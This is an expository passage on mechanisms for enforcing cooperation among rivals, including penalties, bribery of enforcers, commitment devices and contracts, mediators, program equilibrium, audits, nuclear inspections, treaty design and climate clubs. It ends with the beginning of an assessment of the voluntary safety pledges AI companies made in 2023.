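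The benefit of punishment grew over time in the Zurich groups, even though they could not talk. Online participants contributed 73% without penalties, compared with 19% and 38% in Zurich, which probably explains part of the difference. Punishment had little left to add online, so its costs weighed more. Penalties look most worthwhile where cooperation would otherwise be low and the group can agree beforehand on how to use them.

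The effect of penalties on a particular group is hard to predict. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast the outcomes of the second wave. Both groups' average forecasts were hardly better than assuming the same result every time, and none of the 553 forecasters beat the best statistical model. A group deciding whether to adopt penalties will therefore learn more from a trial period than from an expert's opinion.

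### When the enforcer takes bribes

Giving one enforcer the power to punish makes that enforcer worth bribing. In Freidin and colleagues' experiment, three citizens and an official played for 20 rounds. Citizens could contribute up to 20 points, and the official then decided whom to punish, at a cost of 2 points per person. In some groups, each citizen could first offer the official 5 points. If the official accepted, that citizen was safe from punishment that round.

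The official earned 0.13 points for every point that a citizen contributed. If punishment turned a complete free rider into a full contributor for one round, the official gained 2.6 points and spent 2, a net gain of 0.6, whereas taking a bribe earned 5.

Freidin and colleagues also varied the limits on punishment. Under the strict rule, the official could take no more points than a citizen had failed to contribute, so full contributors were safe. Under the loose rule, the official could punish anyone. Bribery reduced cooperation only under the loose rule, where full contributors could still lose points and bribing the official protected citizens more reliably than contributing did. Free riders still offered bribes under the strict rule.

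Limiting whom an enforcer can punish, and by how much, should come before trying to prevent every bribe. The same limits are useful when enforcers keep part of the fines they collect, because they then have a reason to fine the innocent.

### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also weaken the motives that made people cooperate without them. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose significantly over the following twelve weeks and did not fall after the centres dropped the fine.

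Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe the usual explanation, that the fine turned extra care into a service parents could buy, so coming late no longer meant imposing on a teacher. Economists call this crowding out.

Becker's condition can include this effect. Let M be what an actor would give up to avoid guilt or disapproval. Defecting is then a net loss when p × F + M > G, and a fine backfires if it lowers M by more than it raises p × F. Suppose parents value arriving late at between 0 and 20 shekels, spread evenly, and M is 12 shekels. Without a fine, 40% of them come late. If a fine of 10 shekels, charged every time, removes the guilt entirely, 50% do. A fine of 15 would cut the figure to 25% even with no guilt, so the fine in Haifa may have been too small.

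A French city later fined late parents, but lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and persistent offenders could lose their place. Since the city did all of this at once, nobody can tell which part made the difference. The Kyoto households that faced higher electricity prices also kept saving electricity after prices returned to normal, so charging people does not always destroy good habits.

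Penalties risk crowding out goodwill mainly where goodwill already restrains people. A small fine could do harm among rivals who keep a promise because they feel bound by it, especially if an outsider imposes the fine without explaining it. Firms that already treat safety purely as a cost have little goodwill to lose, and deterrence depends on whether the expected penalty exceeds the gain from a violation.

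## Binding commitments and contracts

A fine depends on someone else's decision to impose it. An actor can also bind itself in advance by making its own defection impossible, or worse for itself than cooperating. Economists call this a commitment device. Rivals can then believe the actor's promise even if they think badly of its character.

### Giving up one's own options

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Insisting that $16,000 is his limit achieves little if the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

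The buyer's bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000 works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't get out of it. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000 and leave the third person with nothing. A third person who cares only about money will accept, and the buyer will then be free to pay more. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off is too expensive. Betting with someone whose business depends on never renegotiating would also work.

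Some organisations take options away from their own staff for the same reason. Schelling mentions police forces that use numbered traffic tickets, which officers cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give in to a threat.

The house buyer uses his commitment to get a larger share, but people who want to cooperate need commitments too. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Without it, nobody would lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim if the victim could convincingly promise not to go to the police. Both want this deal, but the victim may have no way to make the promise convincing.

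If an actor makes a promise only to its partner, the partner can waive it. Two firms that promise each other to pay for safeguards can cancel the agreement if both later find them too expensive, even if the public bears most of the danger. To protect outsiders, the firms must owe the promise to someone who represents them and will not accept payment to waive it.

### Deposits, shared ownership and the law

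Each firm can deposit money with an escrow holder, a third party that returns it only if the firm cooperates. In the two-firm table, where a lone defector gains 1, the deposit must be larger than 1. If defecting would bring a permanent lead worth 10, the deposit must be larger than 10. A firm that cannot afford a large fine cannot afford a large deposit either, but its rivals find this out before they rely on its promise.

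A deposit ties up money that could earn a return. If that return is 10% a year, a deposit of 1.5 costs its owner 0.15 a year, while each firm gains 1 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The parties also have to agree on who receives a lost deposit. Anyone who would receive it has a reason to allege breaches that never happened, as does an enforcer who keeps the fines. Giving it to a charity avoids this but leaves the victim without compensation.

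Rivals can also change their incentives by owning part of each other, and Schelling notes that firms in a market with few competitors may exchange shares. Suppose each of two firms owns a fraction *s* of the other's profits. A firm that defects on a cooperator then receives 3(1 − *s*) instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would receive by cooperating if *s* exceeds one third. Above the same threshold, cooperating is also better against a defector, because the firm receives 3*s* from its rival's profits and would receive only 1 by defecting. Competition authorities would probably object to such large holdings.

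Courts can enforce many promises, but often not public pledges. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, point out that courts may not enforce a one-sided promise for lack of consideration, meaning that the other party gave nothing in return. An exchange of promises is easier to enforce than two separate announcements. Legal enforcement also fails if the promiser cannot pay damages, or if courts refuse to uphold the agreement, as they may when competitors agree on prices.

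### A contract between two firms

Suppose the two firms sign a contract under which a firm that defects must pay the other 1.5. Firm A's payoff again comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a contract requires a firm that defects to pay the other firm 1.5. If its rival cooperates, a firm earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, because it pays 1.5 out of the 3 it earns. If its rival defects, it earns 1.5 by cooperating, all from the rival's payment, and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better by 0.5 in both cases, so neither firm needs to trust the other.

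Any payment above 1 deters defection if the courts always detect and prove it. By Becker's condition, a payment of 1.5 works only if they do so more than two-thirds of the time. Unlike the punishments in the Zurich experiments, the contract destroys no wealth, and a betrayed cooperator ends up with more than the 1 it would earn if both defected.

The contract should take effect only if both firms sign. If A alone bound itself to pay 1.5 for defecting, A would cooperate and B would defect, leaving A with 0 and B with 3. Requiring both signatures makes signing safe, because a firm whose rival refuses is no worse off than before. But a firm that expects its rival to refuse gains nothing by signing, so the two can remain without a contract. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found contracts and mediators more effective than repetition or reputation in tests with AI agents, but notes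 that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that makes decisions for actors who delegate to it, following a rule published in advance. Any actor can refuse to use it, and it doesn't need the power to fine anyone. For example, a mediator for the two firms could cooperate on behalf of both if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a firm that delegates alone.

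| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates itself** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects itself** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If B does anything else, A earns the same either way. Delegating therefore never leaves A worse off than defecting, and nobody can exploit a firm for delegating.

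*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) cites a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in any symmetric game, where all players face the same options and payoffs, some mediator makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium. However, the mediator must control the action, because if a firm can delegate its safety spending and then quietly cancel the order, the mediator is only giving advice.

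A mediator can be a person with a fixed mandate. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough one is always aggressive. If the couple face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, both do best to hire flexible lawyers. The paper shows that, with a rich enough set of such devices, two players who meet only once can reach the same outcomes as patient players who meet repeatedly, including outcomes that favor one player over the other.

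### Promises that depend on others

An actor that fears being the only cooperator can promise to cooperate if enough others do. Suppose the ten firms described earlier are offered an agreement that takes effect only once a set number have signed. As before, each cooperator creates a benefit of 2, which is split among the other nine firms. The table shows what each firm earns when exactly the required number sign.

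| Signatures needed | Each signatory earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.11 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 2.00 | no outsiders |

No signatory gains by leaving, because that would cancel the agreement and leave everyone with 1. But if nine firms have signed and only eight signatures are needed, any one of them can leave without cancelling it and earn 2.78 instead of 1.78. Participation therefore tends to fall to the minimum, and firms compete to be outsiders.

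Requiring all ten firms to sign removes the temptation to stay out, but it also lets a single refusal block the agreement. If each firm is independently 95% likely to sign, all ten will sign only 60% of the time, while at least eight will sign 99% of the time. A firm whose signature is required can also demand concessions. Treaties often take effect once only some of the parties have joined. The Paris Agreement, for example, required at least 55 parties responsible for at least 55% of global emissions.

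In an assurance contract, contributors pay only if the total reaches a target. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this rule. It suits stag hunts particularly well. Aumann's hunters each had to be 7/8 sure that the other would come, because hunting alone earned nothing. If they can sign a promise to hunt that binds only if both sign, a hunter who signs earns 9 if the other signs too and loses nothing otherwise. Even a small chance that the other will sign is then enough reason to sign.

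Someone who expects everyone else to refuse still loses nothing by refusing. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a solution, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to those who signed if the agreement fails. If the bonus for the two firms is 0.1, a firm that signs earns 2 if its rival signs and 1.1 if not, compared with 1 either way for refusing, so signing is always better. The organiser risks some money, which it can recover by charging a fee when the agreement succeeds.

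Laboratory groups have had mixed success at raising a required sum together. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and asked each group to raise €120 over ten rounds. Groups that failed risked losing everything they had kept. When the risk was 90%, half the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. When the risk was 50% or 10%, nearly all of them failed. The students could see one another's contributions but had no binding agreement. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) found that a money-back guarantee helped groups fund a shared project, especially when the required sum was high.

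Groups also need to know where a threshold lies. In a 2012 experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually avoided a simulated climate catastrophe when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, because no one could tell whether their contribution would make the difference.

### Conditions that go in circles

Conditional promises can fail to determine an outcome. If two firms each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. The same problem arises when competing AI companies each have a policy of holding back only if the others do. If one firm promises to match its rival and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's.

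Rivals can make each promise depend on the text of the other promise instead of the action that results from it. A firm could promise to cooperate if its rival has signed the same document, and to defect otherwise. Each firm can check whether the documents match before anyone acts, and there is only one possible result.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea to software. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). If both players submit it, each earns 2. A player who submits a different program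 triggers defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This program's weakness is that it defects if the texts differ at all, even if the two programs would behave the same way. A more tolerant program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if not. If the proof system never proves anything false, nobody can exploit such a program.

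When two copies of it meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but the logic leads to cooperation:

1. Let X be the statement that both copies cooperate.
2. If a short enough proof of X exists, each copy will find it and cooperate, so X will be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the programs' code.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X.
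5. So a proof of X exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The proof search has a length limit, so this requires a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs and a large enough limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, extend the idea to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. They show that some designs that look certain to defect against each other cooperate, and some that look certain to cooperate defect, so intuition is a poor guide to how two conditional rules will interact.

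Their results assume that each side can see how the other really operates. A company's bylaws may differ from its actual practice, and its owners can change them after a rival has read them. Even partial information may help. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs could sustain more cooperation when they could learn more about each other.

### Payments that each side promises alone

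Two rivals who cannot agree on a joint contract may still fail to cooperate even if each can make a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating. Jackson and Wilkie show that this can happen even when promises are free to make and certain to be kept, using an example in which two players can each contribute to a shared project.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
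| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by holding back. These promises are still not an equilibrium, because either player can do better by changing its promise. Suppose A instead offers B 1.1 for every contribution that either player makes, including A's own. If A contributes, it receives 2 from B but owes B 1.1, and the remaining 0.9 does not cover the cost of contributing. B can therefore see that A will not contribute. B still will, because the 1.1 outweighs the 1 that B loses by contributing alone. A ends up with 2.9 and B with 0.1.

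As before, T, R and P are the payoffs from defecting alone, cooperating together and defecting together. S is the payoff from cooperating alone. A player that pays its rival to cooperate while it defects must cover the rival's loss of P − S, and can earn almost T − (P − S). Fair promises survive only if T − (P − S) is no more than R. In Jackson and Wilkie's game it is 3 and R is 2. In the two-firm table both are 2, so one-sided promises can just succeed. Tewolde and colleagues summarise the result as a failure of such payments in the prisoner's dilemma, which is too broad because the outcome depends on the payoffs.

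With only two players, each can cancel the other's promise by offering to pay the money back. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding an escrow holder with no stake in the game makes cooperation an equilibrium again. A player can promise to pay its rival and the escrow holder a large sum each if the player itself defects. To undo this promise, the rival would have to refund both payments but would receive only one. Another remedy is a joint contract that forbids side deals.

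### Where commitments break down

Vague terms make a commitment easy to evade. Schelling argues that if a threat or promise depends on an undefined limit, both sides will prefer to decide that no one has crossed it, since carrying out the threat hurts both. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, announced that it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have told whether a country had received a reward, and few believed the announcement. Commitments should depend on something outsiders can observe, even if it is only a rough substitute for what the parties care about. For example, a promise to train no AI model above a stated amount of computing power is easier to enforce than a promise to be careful.

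Exit clauses can undo a contract without anyone breaking it. If a firm can cancel immediately, it can leave, defect the same day and receive the full payoff of 3. If it must give enough notice for its rival to stop cooperating too, leaving only reduces its payoff from 2 to 1. Paris Agreement members must give a year's notice to withdraw, and could not give it in the first three years. Notice protects less when a firm can use the waiting period to prepare a lead in secret, so an exit payment is safer in that case. Banning exit altogether may discourage actors from joining if they cannot foresee their future costs.

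When rivals disagree about how to share the gains, they may race to commit, because whoever first makes a visible, irrevocable demand leaves the other to accept it or get none of the gains. If each commits before learning of the other's demand, neither can back down. Suppose each of the two firms binds itself to accept no less than 2.33 a round, the amount one of them earned in the lopsided arrangement described earlier. Joint cooperation produces only 4 in total, so no arrangement satisfies both, and each ends up with 1. A promise to cooperate on equal terms if the other does the same carries no such risk.

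Rival states sometimes have nobody to hold a deposit, because they may recognise no court above them and may not trust any bank with the money. In earlier centuries they exchanged hostages instead. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use could destroy whatever makes it useful, so that neither has to trust the other afterwards.

Rivals can also divide a large exchange into small steps. If two firms split their safeguards into ten equal stages and each continues only while the other does, a betrayed firm loses a tenth as much. A selfish firm still has a reason to cheat at the last stage, as it does in the last round of a repeated game when it knows the game is ending. Small steps therefore work best when the parties expect to make further agreements and want to show that they can keep one.

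## Checking compliance and bringing in outsiders

Fines, deposits and contracts restrain an actor only if it accepted the terms and someone can show that it broke them. Negotiators often settle what each party must do but leave for later who will check and what will stop outsiders from taking the business that members give up.

### Who checks, and who pays them

Evidence about compliance can come from the actor itself, an auditor it hires, an inspector sent by the other parties, or an insider who speaks up.

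| Who provides the evidence | Who pays | What they can see | When others learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm or state itself | The firm or state | Everything, but it chooses what to report | At the next report, if at all |
| An auditor it hires | The firm or state | Whatever is on site on the agreed days | Weeks or months after a visit |
| An inspector with a right of access | All members, through their fees | Declared sites, and others if the agreement allows | After the next visit |
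| A whistleblower | Nobody, unless there is a reward | Whatever their job lets them see, including secret sites | At any time, or never |

Self-reporting is the cheapest way to check compliance, but few cheats will report themselves. An outside auditor does better only if the auditor can report violations without suffering for it.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost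 about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 of these plants. A randomly chosen half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

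Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of plants were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings were false passes, and the new system cut the rate of false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms signing up.

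The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of them. Honest audits would have achieved much less without such enforcement.

The researchers changed everything at once, so they cannot say which change mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating them would do little if the auditor still needed the plant's business. Rivals who want outside audits can copy the whole package fairly easily by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditor.

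### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN body that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around the time a state would need to make a bomb. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's detection goals set how long a diversion of that size may go unnoticed.

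| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may accept longer delays in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. When its inspectors check a state's accounts by sampling, it has aimed for a 90% chance of detection where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. By Becker's condition, a 20% chance deters a selfish cheat only if the penalty is more than five times the gain.

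Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, objects that a state could turn metal into bomb parts well before a one-month goal expired. Even a prompt alarm would leave too little time for the agency to report to its board and the board to go to the UN Security Council. He adds that tight budgets and resistance from member countries made inspections less frequent than the goals implied. If inspectors cannot detect cheating in time, an agreement has to make cheating take longer, for example by limiting how much weapons-usable material a state may hold.

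Measurement error also makes cheating harder to detect. A plant that extracts plutonium from 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, where the fuel is 1% plutonium, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium. By Cochran's figures, its accounts can be off by 0.5% to 1%, which is 40 to 80 kg a year, or five to ten significant quantities. He concludes that a state with a plant this size could divert a significant quantity in about a month without being caught, unless somebody informed on it.

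An informant can reveal cheating that accounts would not show, but may lose a job or suffer worse for the benefit of strangers. Rewards help, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Such schemes need a fine to share and a court that protects the informant, and neither is likely when the informant's own government is cheating.

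Inspectors also depend on the state to keep letting them in. Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes four Western governments complaining in November 2026 that the agency had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Its last estimate of the stockpile was 440.9 kg, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Even at 20% enrichment, the lowest level that counts as high, that would be more than three significant quantities.

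Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National reported that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that blaming his country reverses cause and effect, since the attacks interrupted the monitoring. Whoever is right, outsiders cannot tell whether a state refuses access because it has something to hide or because it fears another attack. An agreement can reduce this problem by making refusal of access a breach in itself, with its own penalty.

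Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they are looking for, but anyone verifying a slowdown in AI development would first have to agree on something comparable to measure.

### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small

Good inspection does nothing about states that never signed the treaty. No world government can force them to join, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even without an outside authority. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) worked out how little such treaties can achieve.

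Ten states can each contribute to a shared good, such as cleaner air, at a cost of 1. Each contribution brings a benefit of 0.3 to every state, including the one that made it. A state that acts alone loses 0.7, so without a treaty nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. If all ten contribute, each gets 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

Now suppose each state can decide whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to contribute, choosing whichever option earns them more as a group. With *k* contributing members, each member earns 0.3*k* − 1 and each outsider earns 0.3*k*. Members gain from contributing only when 0.3*k* is more than 1, which requires at least four members.

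| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member who left would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | no outsiders | 2.7 |

Nobody leaves a group of four, because the remaining three would stop contributing and the leaver would lose its 0.2. But a member of a larger group gains by leaving, since the others will keep contributing. No outsider joins the four either, because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. The ten states together earn 8, when they could have earned 20. They may earn even less, because a state that expects nobody else to sign gains nothing by signing.

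The stable group is always the smallest one whose members gain by contributing together, so treaties attract the most members when the gains from cooperation are smallest. If each contribution were worth only 0.11 to every state, members would gain only if all ten joined. Full membership would be stable, but each state would gain just 0.1. If each contribution were worth 0.6, a group of two would be stable, although full cooperation would bring every state 5. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can hold about 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperation are small.

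The result assumes that members cut their contributions when one leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* calls this an implicit carrot and stick, because members also do more when somebody joins. The punishment is weak because it hurts the remaining members as well as the one that left. Larger groups can be stable when states differ greatly in their costs and benefits and can pay one another to join. In a laboratory test with no penalty on outsiders, few players joined a coalition that required a fixed contribution, and the group gained little. Players accepted coalitions more readily when members could settle on the lowest contribution that suited them all, because this required less of them.

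### Penalties on non-members

A penalty on outsiders can make full membership stable. When all ten states are members, one that leaves saves its cost of 1 and loses the 0.3 that its own contribution brought it, a gain of 0.7. A penalty of at least 0.7 removes that gain. The same penalty brings in every outsider once four states are contributing, because joining always leaves a newcomer 0.7 worse off before the penalty is counted.

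States can rarely fine outsiders, but they can refuse to trade with them, and this penalty grows with the number of members. Suppose a member and an outsider each lose 0.15 when they stop trading. If four members cut off the other six states, each member would lose 0.9, far more than the 0.2 it gains from the treaty. Before trade is counted, joining costs an outsider a net 0.7. With seven members, an outsider that joins also regains trade worth 1.05 and loses 0.30 by cutting off the two remaining outsiders, which leaves it 0.05 better off. The next state to join gains more. With only six members, joining would leave an outsider 0.25 worse off.

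Seven is therefore a tipping point, and a treaty can avoid getting stuck below it by taking effect only when seven states have signed. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that when a treaty includes such a minimum participation clause, a credible threat of sanctions can sustain full cooperation without ever being carried out. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) adds that linking trade to a shared good creates, at best, a coordination problem like the stag hunt.

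### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of such a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners that damage the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it, and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries ended CFC production by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

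The treaty bans members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market open to the others shrank until staying out made little sense. Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose the ban. The threat was credible because members wanted the ban anyway, to stop factories in non-member states from expanding and selling CFCs to everyone else, a shift known as leakage. Negotiators also planned to ban trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but experts judged this impractical, and it proved unnecessary.

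The agreement combined trade restrictions with help for poorer countries, which had more time to comply and a fund, paid for by richer countries, that covered their costs. Contributions to the fund reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. The problem was also unusually easy to solve. Ozone loss threatened every country, mainly through skin cancer, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes. It is unclear how well the trade ban would have worked without these advantages.

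Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to consent to its next limit, so it could bargain for a generous one or break the rules again. In 2005, Canada's emissions were about 30% above its Kyoto target.

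Penalties work better when the injured party imposes them. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start.

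### Climate clubs

A climate treaty cannot exclude outsiders from a stable climate, but it can reserve other benefits for its members. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. *Earth stewardship* compares the idea with the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade.

Suppose a state sells goods worth 15% of its national income to club members. A 3% tariff would cost it at most 0.45% of that income. The state should join if the club's carbon price would cost it a net 0.3%, but stay out and pay the tariff if the price would cost it 1%. Nordhaus simulated clubs with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. He found that small tariffs could hold a large club together at modest carbon prices, while higher prices needed higher tariffs.

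A club can also reward members directly. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes refunds that give members a reason to join, stay and meet their targets. Unlike tariffs, refunds do not disrupt trade, but someone must first put money into the fund.

Exclusion can be very effective in the laboratory. In a 2005 experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, players in a public goods game could vote to expel members of their group, and contributions rose to nearly 100% of what players had. But an expelled player lost the whole benefit of the group's contributions and could not retaliate. A country outside a climate club still benefits from the members' emissions cuts, loses only some trade, and can impose tariffs of its own.

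### Objections to clubs

Retaliation is the most obvious risk. A report summarised by Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance, finds that large climate coalitions cut emissions considerably, but that retaliatory tariffs can cancel out the gain. It also finds that coalitions are unlikely to last without the United States and Europe, whose large imports make their tariffs hurt. Barrett warns that if outsiders see the terms as unfair, blunt trade restrictions may only start a trade war.

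Penalties also hurt the members that impose them, so a harsher threat is often less credible. Kyoto's members could stop an offender from trading emission permits, but excluding a big seller would have raised the price for every country that needed to buy. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated embargoes between two groups of countries. They found that an embargo could stabilise a global agreement in some cases but be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive in others, depending partly on how much the two groups differed. Barrett adds that governments facing real penalties may weaken the treaty's terms to avoid incurring them.

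Trade law limits what clubs can do. World Trade Organization members must generally treat one another's goods equally, with exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources and do not discriminate arbitrarily. A ban on the harmful product itself, like the Montreal Protocol's, fits these exceptions fairly easily. Nordhaus's club would probably need a change in the law, because a flat tariff on all goods from nonmembers fits them badly. Firms have a similar problem, because competition law may treat a joint refusal to deal with an outsider as an illegal boycott.

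Clubs can also be unfair to poorer members. In the ten-state example, suppose one state gets only 0.05 from each contribution, while the other nine still get 0.3. If all ten contribute, that state ends up with −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get without a treaty. A penalty of 0.95 for staying out is just enough to secure full membership, because the state then ends up with −0.5 whether or not it joins.

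The nine richer states could instead pay it 0.95 to join, which would cost each of them about 0.11 and bring each of them 0.3. Each would still prefer the other eight to pay, so the payment is itself a small social dilemma. The rich members of the Montreal Protocol handled it by dividing the bill according to the United Nations' scale for members' dues.

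## Judging the safety pledges of AI companies

Since 2023, AI companies have made several rounds of public promises about safety. Nearly all are pledges with no stated penalty for breaking them. To judge one, it helps to ask what the company would gain by breaking it, how soon others would notice, what the company would then lose, and whether firms that never signed could take the business that signatories give up.

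The gain from breaking a pledge can be unusually large in AI, because a developer may hope that one breach will win it a permanent lead. A pledge therefore has to do well on the other three tests.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

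Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that it had met each one. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments.

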